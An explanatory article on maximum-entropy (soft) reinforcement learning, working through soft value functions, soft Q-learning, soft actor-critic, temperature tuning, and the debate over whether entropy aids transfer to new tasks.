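# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and transfer to new tasks

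## Reinforcement learning, entropy and what it means to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Standard methods maximise only expected reward. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning, also called soft reinforcement learning, also aims to keep the agent's choice of actions as random as the reward allows, with entropy as the measure of randomness. Work on such objectives goes back at least to the mid-2000s, and methods that use neural networks revived interest in them in the late 2010s. Proponents expect the randomness to help when the task changes, because an agent that still has several ways of acting should need less time to adjust.

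### States, actions and values

A small example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the vocabulary. The world is a column of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells and can move up or down. Reaching the top or bottom cell ends the episode. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The agent's cell is its state and its move is its action. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

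G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the third move counts for 0.81.

The value function V(s) is an agent's expected return from state s if it follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. Under the policy "always down", the middle cell has a value of 0.9, since the reward comes on the second move. The Q-value of moving down there is also 0.9, but the Q-value of moving up is only 0.73, because the detour delays the reward by two moves. If the agent instead flips a coin to choose each move, the middle cell's value is only 0.38, since half the episodes end at the top with no reward.

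The best policy in this world has no randomness in it, and that holds for every fully observed problem with finitely many states and actions. The value of a state is an average of Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

A stochastic policy's value in a state is the average Q-value of its actions there, and an average never exceeds its largest term. Moving all the probability in each state to an action with the highest Q-value therefore lowers no state's value. The same step can be repeated with the new policy's Q-function. Because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the values eventually stop improving, and the resulting policy is optimal.

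Randomness can still leave expected reward unchanged. If γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward, and an agent that flips a coin in the middle cell but steps down from the other two does exactly as well as one that always moves down. Expected reward alone gives no reason to prefer either policy, but an entropy term favours the coin flip.

Random choice helps when the agent neither knows the task fully nor remembers what it has already tried. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe a cookie hidden in one of two jars. A policy that always looks in the left jar may never find it, but a random policy eventually will. An agent with a memory could look left and then right, with no randomness.

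### Three standard algorithms

Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the best policy from experience. After each move, it shifts Q(s, a) a small step towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In *Q-learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge in finite problems, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

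Finding the best action at every step is too slow when actions are continuous, like the torques on a robot's joints. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) therefore trained a second neural network, the actor, to output a single action for each state, adjusting the actor to raise the Q-value of its actions. Their method, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), adds noise to those actions only to gather varied experience, and they switched the noise off for testing.

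*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. It raises the probabilities of actions that did better than expected and removes the incentive to change any probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update. The policy samples its actions from these probabilities, and the training loss can include an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, though Schulman and colleagues left the bonus out of their benchmark on seven simulated robot tasks.

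DDPG, Q-learning and PPO all maximise expected reward, but they differ in how they randomise their actions. DDPG and Q-learning add randomness from outside the learned policy. Q-learning often does this with an ε-greedy rule, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε, regardless of its estimates. PPO samples its actions from the policy it is training.

### Entropy

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how hard its outcome is to predict:

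H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, and 0 log 0 counted as 0, three policies over two actions come out as follows:

- (0.5, 0.5): 0.347 + 0.347 = 0.693
- (0.9, 0.1): 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325
- (1, 0): 0

The maximum entropy for n actions is log n, reached when all are equally likely. For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, and the result can be negative, so only differences between policies mean much. Entropy also doesn't depend on how good the actions are, so an even choice between two good actions and an even choice between two useless ones both have an entropy of 0.693.

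These figures are action entropies, each describing the policy's choice in one state. State entropy describes how evenly the agent's visits are spread over the environment's states. Trajectory entropy is the entropy over whole episodes, where each episode's full sequence of states and actions is one random outcome.

A policy with higher action and trajectory entropy can have lower state entropy. Suppose eight rooms form a ring, and an agent makes seven moves from a fixed starting room. If it always goes clockwise, its action entropy is zero, and so is its trajectory entropy, because every episode is the same. But it visits each room exactly once, so its state entropy over the episode reaches the maximum, log 8 = 2.08. If it instead flips a coin before each move, action entropy is at its maximum of 0.693 per move and trajectory entropy is 7 × 0.693 = 4.85, but state entropy drops to 1.91 because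 the agent keeps doubling back. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) proposes training an agent to make sweeps like the clockwise one, with each move depending on where it has already been.

State entropy can be calculated in more than one way. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) takes the entropy of the agent's state and action at each step and adds up the steps. The clockwise walker scores zero by that measure, since its room at any given moment is certain. Earlier work pooled all the visits in an episode before calculating the entropy, which gives the walker's score of 2.08. Comparing two results on "state entropy" therefore requires checking which calculation each one used.

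Tiapkin and colleagues also show, using the chain rule for entropy, that the entropy of a trajectory is the expected sum, over all steps, of the entropy of the policy's choice and the entropy of the environment's response. If the environment responds predictably, the second term is zero and the uniform policy has the highest trajectory entropy, as with the coin flips in the ring. If the environment is noisy, an agent can also raise trajectory entropy by going where the outcomes of its actions are least certain. The usual MaxEnt objective counts only the entropy of the policy's choices, so the common description of MaxEnt training as maximising trajectory entropy alongside reward is exact only where the environment adds no randomness. Even then, Tiapkin and colleagues point out, a policy that maximises trajectory entropy generally spreads its visits less than one trained for visitation entropy.

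*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the MaxEnt objective with methods that raise entropy only at the current step. The MaxEnt objective sums entropy over current and future steps, so it also favours moves towards states where the agent will have several good options. PPO's entropy bonus applies only to the current step. It rewards a spread of actions in the current state but adds nothing to the value function for future entropy.

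Evenly spread experience also isn't necessarily informative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a case with a starting state, two further states and two possible worlds. The action TEST leads to a state that reveals which world the agent is in, while RANDOM leads to either of the two further states with equal probability in both worlds. The policy with the highest state entropy always picks RANDOM, so an agent following it learns nothing about which world it is in.

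### What changes between tasks, and how to score the result

Transfer means using what an agent learned on one or more source tasks to do better, or learn faster, on a target task. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to illustrate how tasks can differ. The reward may change, for instance from distance covered to distance minus a penalty for acceleration. The dynamics may change, so that the same torque produces a different movement. The starting conditions may change, so that the runner begins somewhere else or in another posture. Tasks can also differ in other ways, such as the range of torques available, but these three matter most for the dispute about entropy. Each has its own research community. *Explore-Go* (2024) explains that work on multiple goals varies the reward, while work on moving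 robots from simulation to reality varies the dynamics or the camera images. Several popular benchmarks for generalisation vary only the starting state.

Suppose an agent has trained in the column of cells with the reward at the bottom, and the reward then moves to the top. The values below are for an agent that starts in the middle cell and uses the same probabilities in every cell, with γ = 0.9.

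| Probability of (down, up) | Action entropy | Value on the source task | Value on the target task, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The slightly random policy loses little reward on the source task and gains almost none on the target task, at least at first. It reaches the new reward about once in 82 episodes, so a learning algorithm has some reward to learn from, whereas the deterministic policy never reaches it. But applying an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.2 to the deterministic policy produces exactly the behaviour in the table's middle row. In this example, noise that an engineer adds when the task changes can therefore replace entropy that the policy kept from training.

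The last column of the table gives the zero-shot score, which is performance on the target task with no further training. Speed of fine-tuning is a separate measure. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) counts the steps an agent needs to reach 95 per cent of maximum performance on the target task. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) fixes the budget of data and computation and compares final scores within it. A third measure is performance after training has levelled off. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Zhu and colleagues note that a performance threshold close to the optimum mostly tests how well an agent can eventually master the task, while a low one tests how quickly it adapts.

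Each of these scores needs a baseline, usually an agent that learns the target task from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) raises the question of whether to count the time spent training on the source task. When an agent trains for a million steps on the source task and then needs 200,000 fewer steps on the target, transfer looks like a gain if the source training is treated as already done, but a loss if those million steps are counted.

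How well an agent learned the source task can confound any claim about entropy and transfer. In the experiments of *Is Exploration All You Need?*, many of the agents that did best on the target task had learned the source task poorly or had failed to converge on it. The coin-flipping policy in the table is an extreme case, with the worst score before the change and the best after it. An agent that has learned little often has high entropy because it is still close to random, not because it has kept several good actions available. A fair test has to compare agents that did about equally well on the source task.

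The score also depends on how the tester runs the policy. Eysenbach and Levine observed that many MaxEnt papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate its deterministic counterpart. A good result in such a test is evidence about the training, but the agent no longer acts randomly during the test.

Researchers disagree about whether a MaxEnt policy adapts to a new task because of the entropy it retains or because of something else in its training. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that entropy keeps alternatives available, so a policy that has learned many ways of doing a task is a good starting point for a more specific one. A second view is that entropy helps during training, through better exploration or easier optimisation, and that reward maximisation doesn't need it afterwards. A third view is that the diversity that transfers is in the states an agent reaches or the skills it acquires,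 not in the spread of its single actions.

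## How soft value functions work

The MaxEnt objective adds the entropy of each choice to the reward and sums both over an episode:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

E is the average over the episodes that the policy π produces, and H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in the state at step t. The temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. At α = 0.5, an even choice between two actions, which has an entropy of 0.693, counts as much as a reward of 0.35.

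### Deriving the soft value and the soft policy

The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected reward from now on, plus α times the entropy of every choice from the next state on. It leaves out the entropy of the current choice because it assumes the agent has already chosen a. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by separating the two sums, starting the reward sum at the current step and the entropy sum one step later. The soft value V(s) also includes the entropy of the current choice.

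Consider one state in which the agent already knows the soft Q-value of each action. It needs the probabilities π(a) that make this total as large as possible:

Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) = Σ π(a) [Q(a) − α log π(a)]

The solution takes four steps.

1. Let Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/α), and define p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so p is a possible policy.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z.
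3. Put this into the total. It becomes α log Z − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).
4. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when π = p. The best policy is therefore p, and the best total is α log Z.

That best total is the soft value:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Since Z = exp(V/α), the best policy is

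π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Actions with equal soft Q-values get equal probabilities, and an action whose soft Q-value is lower by α is about 2.7 times less likely. Step 3 also shows that every other policy falls short of V(s) by α times its KL divergence from the best one.

The soft Bellman equation connects each state to the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The derivation so far covers a single choice, but Haarnoja and colleagues prove in their 2017 work on deep energy-based policies that the same formula is optimal over whole episodes. From any policy's soft Q-function Q, they define a new policy with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). If the agent uses the new policy for its next choice and the old one afterwards, step 4 shows that the total doesn't fall. The same argument applies to using the new policy for the next two choices, then three, and so on. In the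 limit the agent always follows the new policy, and its soft Q-values are at least as high as before in every state. Any policy without the exponential form can be improved this way, so the optimal policy must have that form.

For continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, and V can be lower than the best Q-value. For example, if the available actions fill an interval of width 0.5 and all have a Q-value of 1, then V = 1 + α log 0.5, which is about 0.31 at α = 1.

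### Why the update converges, and what happens at zero temperature

The soft Bellman equation defines Q in terms of itself, so algorithms solve it by repetition. They start from any guess, compute V from it, compute a new Q from V, and repeat. Suppose two guesses, Q₁ and Q₂, differ by at most ε for every state and action. Then

α log Σ exp(Q₁/α) ≤ α log Σ exp((Q₂ + ε)/α) = ε + α log Σ exp(Q₂/α)

The constant ε factors out of the sum as exp(ε/α), and taking the logarithm and multiplying by α turns that factor back into ε. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two soft values also differ by at most ε. The update then multiplies them by γ and adds the same reward to both, so the new guesses differ by at most γε.

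An update that always brings guesses closer together by a fixed factor is a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeating the update converges to that solution from any starting point. The largest error halves within seven rounds at γ = 0.9 and within 69 at γ = 0.99. Adding a constant to every Q-value raises the ordinary maximum in Q-learning by that constant, just as it raises the soft maximum, so the guarantee is the same with and without entropy.

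With n actions, the sum inside V is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times that term. This gives

max Q ≤ V ≤ max Q + α log n

As α goes to zero, the two bounds meet, the soft value becomes the ordinary maximum, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the one used in Q-learning. As α grows, reward matters less, and the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

### Two routes

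Suppose an agent starts at a fork, with no discounting. Route L gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode. Route R gives no reward and leads to a second state with three actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that maximises only reward always takes L, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

The soft solution works backwards from the end. At α = 1:

- In the second state each action has a Q-value of 1, so V = log(3e) = 1 + log 3 = 2.10.
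- At the fork, Q(L) = 1.5 and Q(R) = 0 + 2.10 = 2.10.
- The soft value of the fork is log(e^1.5 + e^2.10) = 2.54.
- The probability of taking R is exp(2.10 − 2.54), or about 0.65.

The agent now prefers the route with the lower reward, because the free choice among three actions adds 1.10 to that route's soft value. As a result, the soft policy earns an average reward of 1.18, compared with 1.5 for always taking L. At α = 0.1 the three-way choice adds only 0.11, so Q(R) = 1.11 and the probability of R drops to about 0.02. The two routes are equally likely at α = 0.46.

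If L also gives a reward of 1, the agent takes R with probability 0.75, because the policy takes each of the four equally rewarded paths with probability 0.25 and three of them go through R. This holds at every temperature α, because the advantage of R, α log 3, is proportional to α. Standard reward maximisation has no preference between L and R.

When the environment is predictable and there is no discounting, the probability of any trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward/α). *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) describes this as a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories, after the law in physics under which low-energy states are exponentially more likely.

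If the entropy bonus applies only to the current action, the policy still randomizes at the fork, but the value of the second state is just the reward of 1. The probability of R is then exp(1/α)/(exp(1/α) + exp(1.5/α)), which gives no credit for the three actions that follow.

| Probability of taking R | Standard reward maximisation | Entropy bonus on the current action | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
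| L pays 1.5, α = 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| L pays 1.5, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| L pays 1, any α | no preference | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The MaxEnt objective rewards having more actions available, whether or not they lead to different outcomes. Three buttons with the same effect would raise Q(R) as much as three doors to different rooms, although only the doors would give the agent alternatives if the task changed.

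The same example shows why the theory appeared well before it could be used with neural networks. If z(s) = exp(V(s)/α), the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the soft Bellman equation becomes z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)/α) z(s′), which is linear in z. At the fork with α = 1, it gives z = e^1.5 + 3e = 12.6. Kappen published a related theory for continuous time in 2005, and Todorov published a family of control problems with this linear structure in 2007. The linearity later allowed researchers to combine solutions to old tasks. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy principle to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 thesis derives the soft Bellman equation, and Fox, Pakman and Tishby gave the contraction proof above in 2016.

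### Soft Q-learning

Two parts of this recipe become impractical when actions are continuous and a neural network represents Q. Computing V requires an integral over all actions. Acting requires drawing actions with probability exp((Q − V)/α), which is hard because the network's Q-function can have any shape. Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles both by sampling, and it repeats four steps.

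1. A sampling network receives the current state and some random noise, and outputs an action. The agent takes the action and stores the result in a replay memory.
2. For a batch of stored experience, the algorithm draws several possible next actions from a proposal distribution q and averages exp(Q/α)/q(a). Dividing by q corrects for the fact that q produces some actions more often than others. The logarithm of the average, times α, estimates V.
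3. The Q-network moves towards r + γV. A delayed copy of the network supplies V, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.
4. The sampling network changes so that its actions follow exp((Q − V)/α) more closely.

Step 4 uses Stein variational gradient descent. For each state, it draws a set of actions and computes a direction in which to move each one. One part of the direction points uphill on the Q-function, and the other, weighted by α, pushes the action away from its neighbours. The actions therefore gather around the peaks of the Q-function without all landing on the same point. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that without the repulsion, the sampling network would learn only the most probable action, and its update would be the same as DDPG's actor update.

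In a simple test, a point on a plane started midway between four symmetric goals. Policies from soft Q-learning went to all four, whereas DDPG committed to one at random. In a second test, a simulated snake earned a reward for swimming fast in either direction and a larger one for crossing a finish line on one side. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming towards the line, compared with 80 per cent of the DDPG runs. Both algorithms received extra exploration noise, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap.

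Once the soft policies had found the larger reward, they stopped swimming the other way. The entropy term had kept them trying both directions only while the two had similar values, which limits how much variety a well-trained soft policy can carry into a new task. The 2017 work also used a soft policy as the starting point for learning new tasks, after training it on a source task that deliberately rewarded movement in any direction.

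### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the optimal policy, but it converges to that function only to the extent that the sampling network matches exp((Q − V)/α). *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) removed this dependence by estimating the soft Q-function of the agent's current policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) alternates between evaluating that policy and improving it.

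Evaluation moves the Q-network towards

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy. The average of −log π(a′|s′) is the policy's entropy in s′, so this is the term through which future entropy enters the values.

For improvement, SAC restricts the policy to a Gaussian, or bell curve. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension of the action, and training adjusts them to reduce the average of

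α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a Gaussian policy to maximize the expected Q-value plus α times the policy's entropy. This has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence between the policy and exp(Q/α)/Z, because Z doesn't depend on the policy. SAC computes each action as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise, so it can calculate how a small change in the mean or standard deviation would change Q. A squashing function then maps the action into the permitted range, and SAC corrects the action's probability density to match. SAC also trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, since a single network tends to overestimate.

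With finitely many actions and exact calculations, this alternation converges to the best policy within the chosen family. For SAC, that is the best Gaussian, which may differ greatly from the soft-optimal policy.

On simulated robot benchmarks, SAC roughly matched other methods on the easier tasks and beat them by a large margin on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on a four-legged "Ant" or on two humanoid tasks. To test what entropy contributed, SAC was also compared with a deterministic variant without entropy on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. The variant's five runs ended with very different returns, whereas SAC's five were consistent. The variant lacked the random policy and the entropy terms in both the policy update and the value function, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

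Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated the two uses of entropy in SAC. They kept entropy in the policy update and removed it from the value function, which turns the MaxEnt objective into an entropy bonus on the current action. In a large set of experiments, this version, SACLite, matched or exceeded full SAC in both performance and robustness. Entropy in the value function, which distinguishes MaxEnt from a plain entropy bonus, therefore appears unnecessary for SAC's benchmark results, though it may still matter when the task changes.

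Yu and colleagues also found that future entropy can mislead the agent, especially in tasks where an episode can end early. In SAC the policy's entropy is usually negative. Suppose it averages −6 per step and γ = 0.99. Future entropy then lowers the soft Q-value by 594α. If every episode has the same length, almost every action receives this penalty and the ranking of actions barely changes. But if the episode ends when a robot falls over, falling stops the penalty, which gives the agent an incentive to fall that isn't part of the task's reward. Positive entropy instead rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

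### Setting the temperature

The original SAC used a fixed temperature, set indirectly by scaling the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten. In the two-route example, this would lower the probability of R from 0.65 to 0.02. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC was very sensitive to the reward scale. On the Ant task, small rewards left the policy nearly uniform. With large rewards, SAC learned quickly at first, but the policy then became almost deterministic and got stuck on a poor solution. The best scale differed from task to task.

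Later that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made the adjustment automatic. In this version the agent maximises reward alone, subject to the condition that its average entropy stays at or above a target H̄. The temperature becomes a quantity that the algorithm learns, by gradient descent on

J(α) = α (E[H(π)] − H̄)

α falls when the policy is more random than the target, which gives reward more weight, and rises when the policy is less random. The target applies to average randomness over the states the agent visits, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

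The usual entropy target is −1 for each action dimension, or −6 for HalfCheetah, which has six. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, so −1 corresponds to a width of 0.37. Each action dimension runs from −1 to 1 after squashing, so the target allows about as much spread as a uniform choice over 18 per cent of the range. The average randomness of a trained SAC agent therefore depends mainly on a number that an engineer chose, and is a poor guide to how many good ways of doing the task exist. Both 2018 papers also removed this randomness in testing by scoring SAC on its mean action, which generally earned more than sampled actions on Ant.

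In more recent work, Zhan and colleagues criticise the automatic rule because the soft Q-function contains the temperature α, so the values the network is learning shift whenever α does. They also object that the rule considers only the entropy of single steps and applies one target everywhere. The claim about a single target is overstated, because the 2018 condition constrains only the average entropy. Their alternative trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future entropy, and neither quantity contains α. It then tunes α so that the entropy of the whole trajectory meets a set target.

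Adding this to an existing SAC variant raised the score on the simulated Humanoid from 10,829 to 12,542. SAC itself scored 9,336. But for Humanoid and the two-legged Walker2d, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the negative entropy target by 20, because random actions make these robots fall. If the base target is −1 per dimension, the new target leaves almost no spread in each action. The gain on Humanoid therefore isn't evidence for keeping a policy random.

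Adamczyk and colleagues tracked the temperature during training on Humanoid. The standard rule first cut it so quickly that the policy became nearly deterministic, then raised it again. Their replacement, which outperformed the standard rule on that task, lowers the temperature steadily towards zero and slows down whenever rewards fluctuate strongly. An agent trained this way ends close to standard reward maximisation, with entropy serving only as an aid during training.

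### One peak or several

A Gaussian has a single peak, which training can move or widen but can't split in two. This matters when two actions are good and the actions between them are bad. For example, if a car has an obstacle straight ahead, steering to −0.8 or +0.8 avoids it, but steering to 0 does not. The soft-optimal policy then has two peaks, each assumed here to be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

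A Gaussian that covers only one of the peaks has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the soft-optimal policy. The best Gaussian centred between them has a divergence of about 10, because roughly three quarters of its actions fall well outside both peaks. SAC's update therefore settles on one peak, and the policy's actions vary only around that way of steering. By step 3 of the derivation, the agent loses only 0.69α by dropping the other peak, or 0.07 at α = 0.1.

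The problem doesn't arise with a finite list of actions, because the policy stores a separate probability for each action and can spread probability over any number of them. In continuous tasks, a Gaussian policy can still produce some variety, because small differences between early actions can lead the agent into different states, where its mean action may also differ.

Soft Q-learning's sampling network was an early way around the limit of a single cluster of actions. Most current methods use diffusion or flow models, which also start from random noise. A diffusion policy removes the noise in steps, often about 20, until an action remains. A flow policy moves the noise along a learned velocity field to produce an action. Both can map a single cluster of noise to several clusters of actions.

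The MaxEnt objective is hard to apply to such a policy for two reasons. Flow models normally learn from samples of the target distribution, but exp(Q/α)/Z can't be sampled directly. The objective also needs the probability of each action, which takes a lot of computation for a flow. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAME, which generates candidate actions and weights each by exp(Q/α). Z cancels because it is the same for all candidates in a state. One version of FLAME estimates action probabilities by following the flow in five small steps during training, but it still produces each action in a single step when the agent acts.

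Li and colleagues repeated the test with four symmetric goals. SAC, which has an entropy term but a Gaussian policy, went to one goal. FLAME without its entropy term also went to one, as did SDAC, a diffusion method that Li and colleagues also class as lacking entropy regulation. Full FLAME, which combines a flexible policy with an entropy term, reached all four, so neither feature was enough alone in this test.

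The benchmark scores are less clear-cut. FLAME's stronger version scored 6,987 on Humanoid against 4,623 for SAC, but on HalfCheetah the scores were 11,945 and 11,380, with standard deviations of over 460 for both. TD3, an improved DDPG that maximises reward alone, scored 5,824 on Humanoid, also beating SAC. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since FLAME needs about 0.1 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.04 for SAC and between 0.25 and 0.88 for diffusion methods.

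*Drift, Then Spread* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DriftSpread, which avoids computing probabilities. Its policy also maps noise to an action in one step. Each training round has two stages. The "drift" stage moves sampled actions toward higher Q-values and trains the network to reproduce them. The "spread" stage adds random noise to the new actions, with a variance proportional to the temperature, and trains the network to match the wider distribution. Luo and colleagues prove that for a fixed Q-function, with perfect fitting and ever smaller steps, the policy converges to exp(Q/α)/Z. In a test with a ring-shaped target, the full method reproduced the ring's width, while a version with only the drift stage stayed in a thin line around the ring at every temperature.

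DriftSpread earned the highest combined score among 14 methods, including SAC, TD3 and a range of diffusion and flow policies, across five simulated robot tasks. But its value function leaves out the entropy term, because Luo and colleagues followed earlier work on diffusion and flow policies. In the two-route example, it would therefore take R with probability 0.38, like an agent with an entropy bonus, rather than 0.65. DriftSpread can keep several distinct actions in its current state, but its value function doesn't favour moving to states that offer more of them. FLAME does include future entropy in its value function. Luo and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, and they say tests on real robots would help assess changes in a system's dynamics.

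## The case that entropy keeps options open

Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) argue that standard training teaches an agent the best way to do a task, while MaxEnt training tries to teach it "all of the ways". For example, a robot could first learn every way of moving forward, then use that policy as the starting point for learning to run or bound.

A policy that is nearly optimal for one task is often nearly deterministic, which Haarnoja and colleagues say makes it a poor starting point for the next. If a robot has learned only to run east and must now run north, it almost never tries the new direction, so it collects little experience to learn from. They propose training with the entropy term on a broad source task, and they tested this on a simulated robot in hallways. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach, 2021) makes a similar case with a robot that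 learns many routes for pushing an object to a goal, so a new obstacle blocks only some of them.

This argument does not determine how much randomness an agent should keep. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) give an exact answer for one kind of problem.

### Retrying until something works

Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that doesn't know which task it faces. It succeeds only if it produces one trajectory, τ*, and it has a belief p(τ) about which trajectory that is. After each failure it tries again with the same policy. They compare this to a physician who can't observe a patient's illness and prescribes one treatment after another, hoping to cure the patient in as few visits as possible.

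If the policy produces τ* with probability π(τ*), the agent needs 1/π(τ*) tries on average, so a probability of 0.25 means four tries. Averaging over the agent's beliefs gives

expected tries = Σ p(τ)/π(τ)

The best policy follows in four steps.

1. Move a small amount of probability, δ, from one trajectory to another. The expected tries rise by about δp/π² for the trajectory that loses probability and fall by about δp/π² for the one that gains it.
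2. At the optimum no such move helps, so p/π² must have the same value, c, for every trajectory.
3. Therefore π = √(p/c), which means that π is proportional to √p.
4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so π(τ) = √p(τ)/Σ√p. Substituting this into the formula above gives a minimum of (Σ√p)² tries.

Suppose there are two possible tasks, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.949 and 0.316, and dividing each by their sum gives a policy of (0.75, 0.25). This policy takes 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 tries on average.

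| Policy | Tries if the likely task is the real one | Tries if the unlikely task is the real one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | never succeeds | infinite |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.1 | 10 | 2 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A policy that tries each task in proportion to its probability of being the real one does no better than a policy that tries every task equally often. With n possible tasks, both take n tries on average. Trying tasks in proportion to the square root of their probability does better because it gives unlikely tasks a share of tries larger than their probability, which reduces the number of tries needed when one of them is the real task.

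MaxEnt training can produce this policy. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the optimal MaxEnt policy chooses each trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). If α = 1 and each trajectory earns a total reward of ½ log p(τ), that probability is proportional to √p(τ). In the example, the two rewards are −0.05 and −1.15, which differ by log 3, so the agent tries the likely task three times as often as the other. If success depends only on where an episode ends, the agent can receive the whole reward at the last step.

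Eysenbach and Levine tested this on ten randomly generated problems, each with a single choice among five actions. They gave a maximum-entropy agent noisy rewards averaging ½ log p, and its expected number of tries converged to the minimum.

### A game against an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that MaxEnt training is equivalent to a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then replaces the reward function with whichever one in a limited set is worst for that policy.

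If an agent follows π, the average of −log q(a) for any distribution q equals the entropy of π plus the KL divergence of π from q. The smallest average that any q can produce is therefore the entropy of π, reached when q = π. At α = 1 this gives

E[Σ r] + H(π) = min over q of E[Σ (r − log q)]

The left side is the MaxEnt objective, and the right side is the ordinary expected reward after the adversary has added −log q(a) to each action's reward. Maximising one therefore maximises the other.

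In Eysenbach and Levine's example, one action has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 1. The soft policy at α = 1 chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary's best response is to set q equal to the policy, which adds 0.31 to the first reward and 1.31 to the second, so both actions give 2.31.

| Policy | Expected original reward | Expected reward against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
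| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.73, 0.27) | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.19 |

This adversary never lowers a reward, because −log q can't be negative. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that every reward function in the set is therefore easier than the original, which isn't in the set.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove this oddity by penalising the policy's KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding its entropy. With n actions the two objectives differ by the constant log n per choice, so the best policy is the same. But each of the adversary's cuts is smaller by that constant, so in the example it now cuts the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, and both actions give a reward of 1.62. In general the adversary can cut the reward of each action a by d(a), where a negative d(a) is a raise, as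 long as the average of exp(d(a)/α) over the actions in that state is at most 1. It can therefore cut one action's reward only if it raises another's in the same state.

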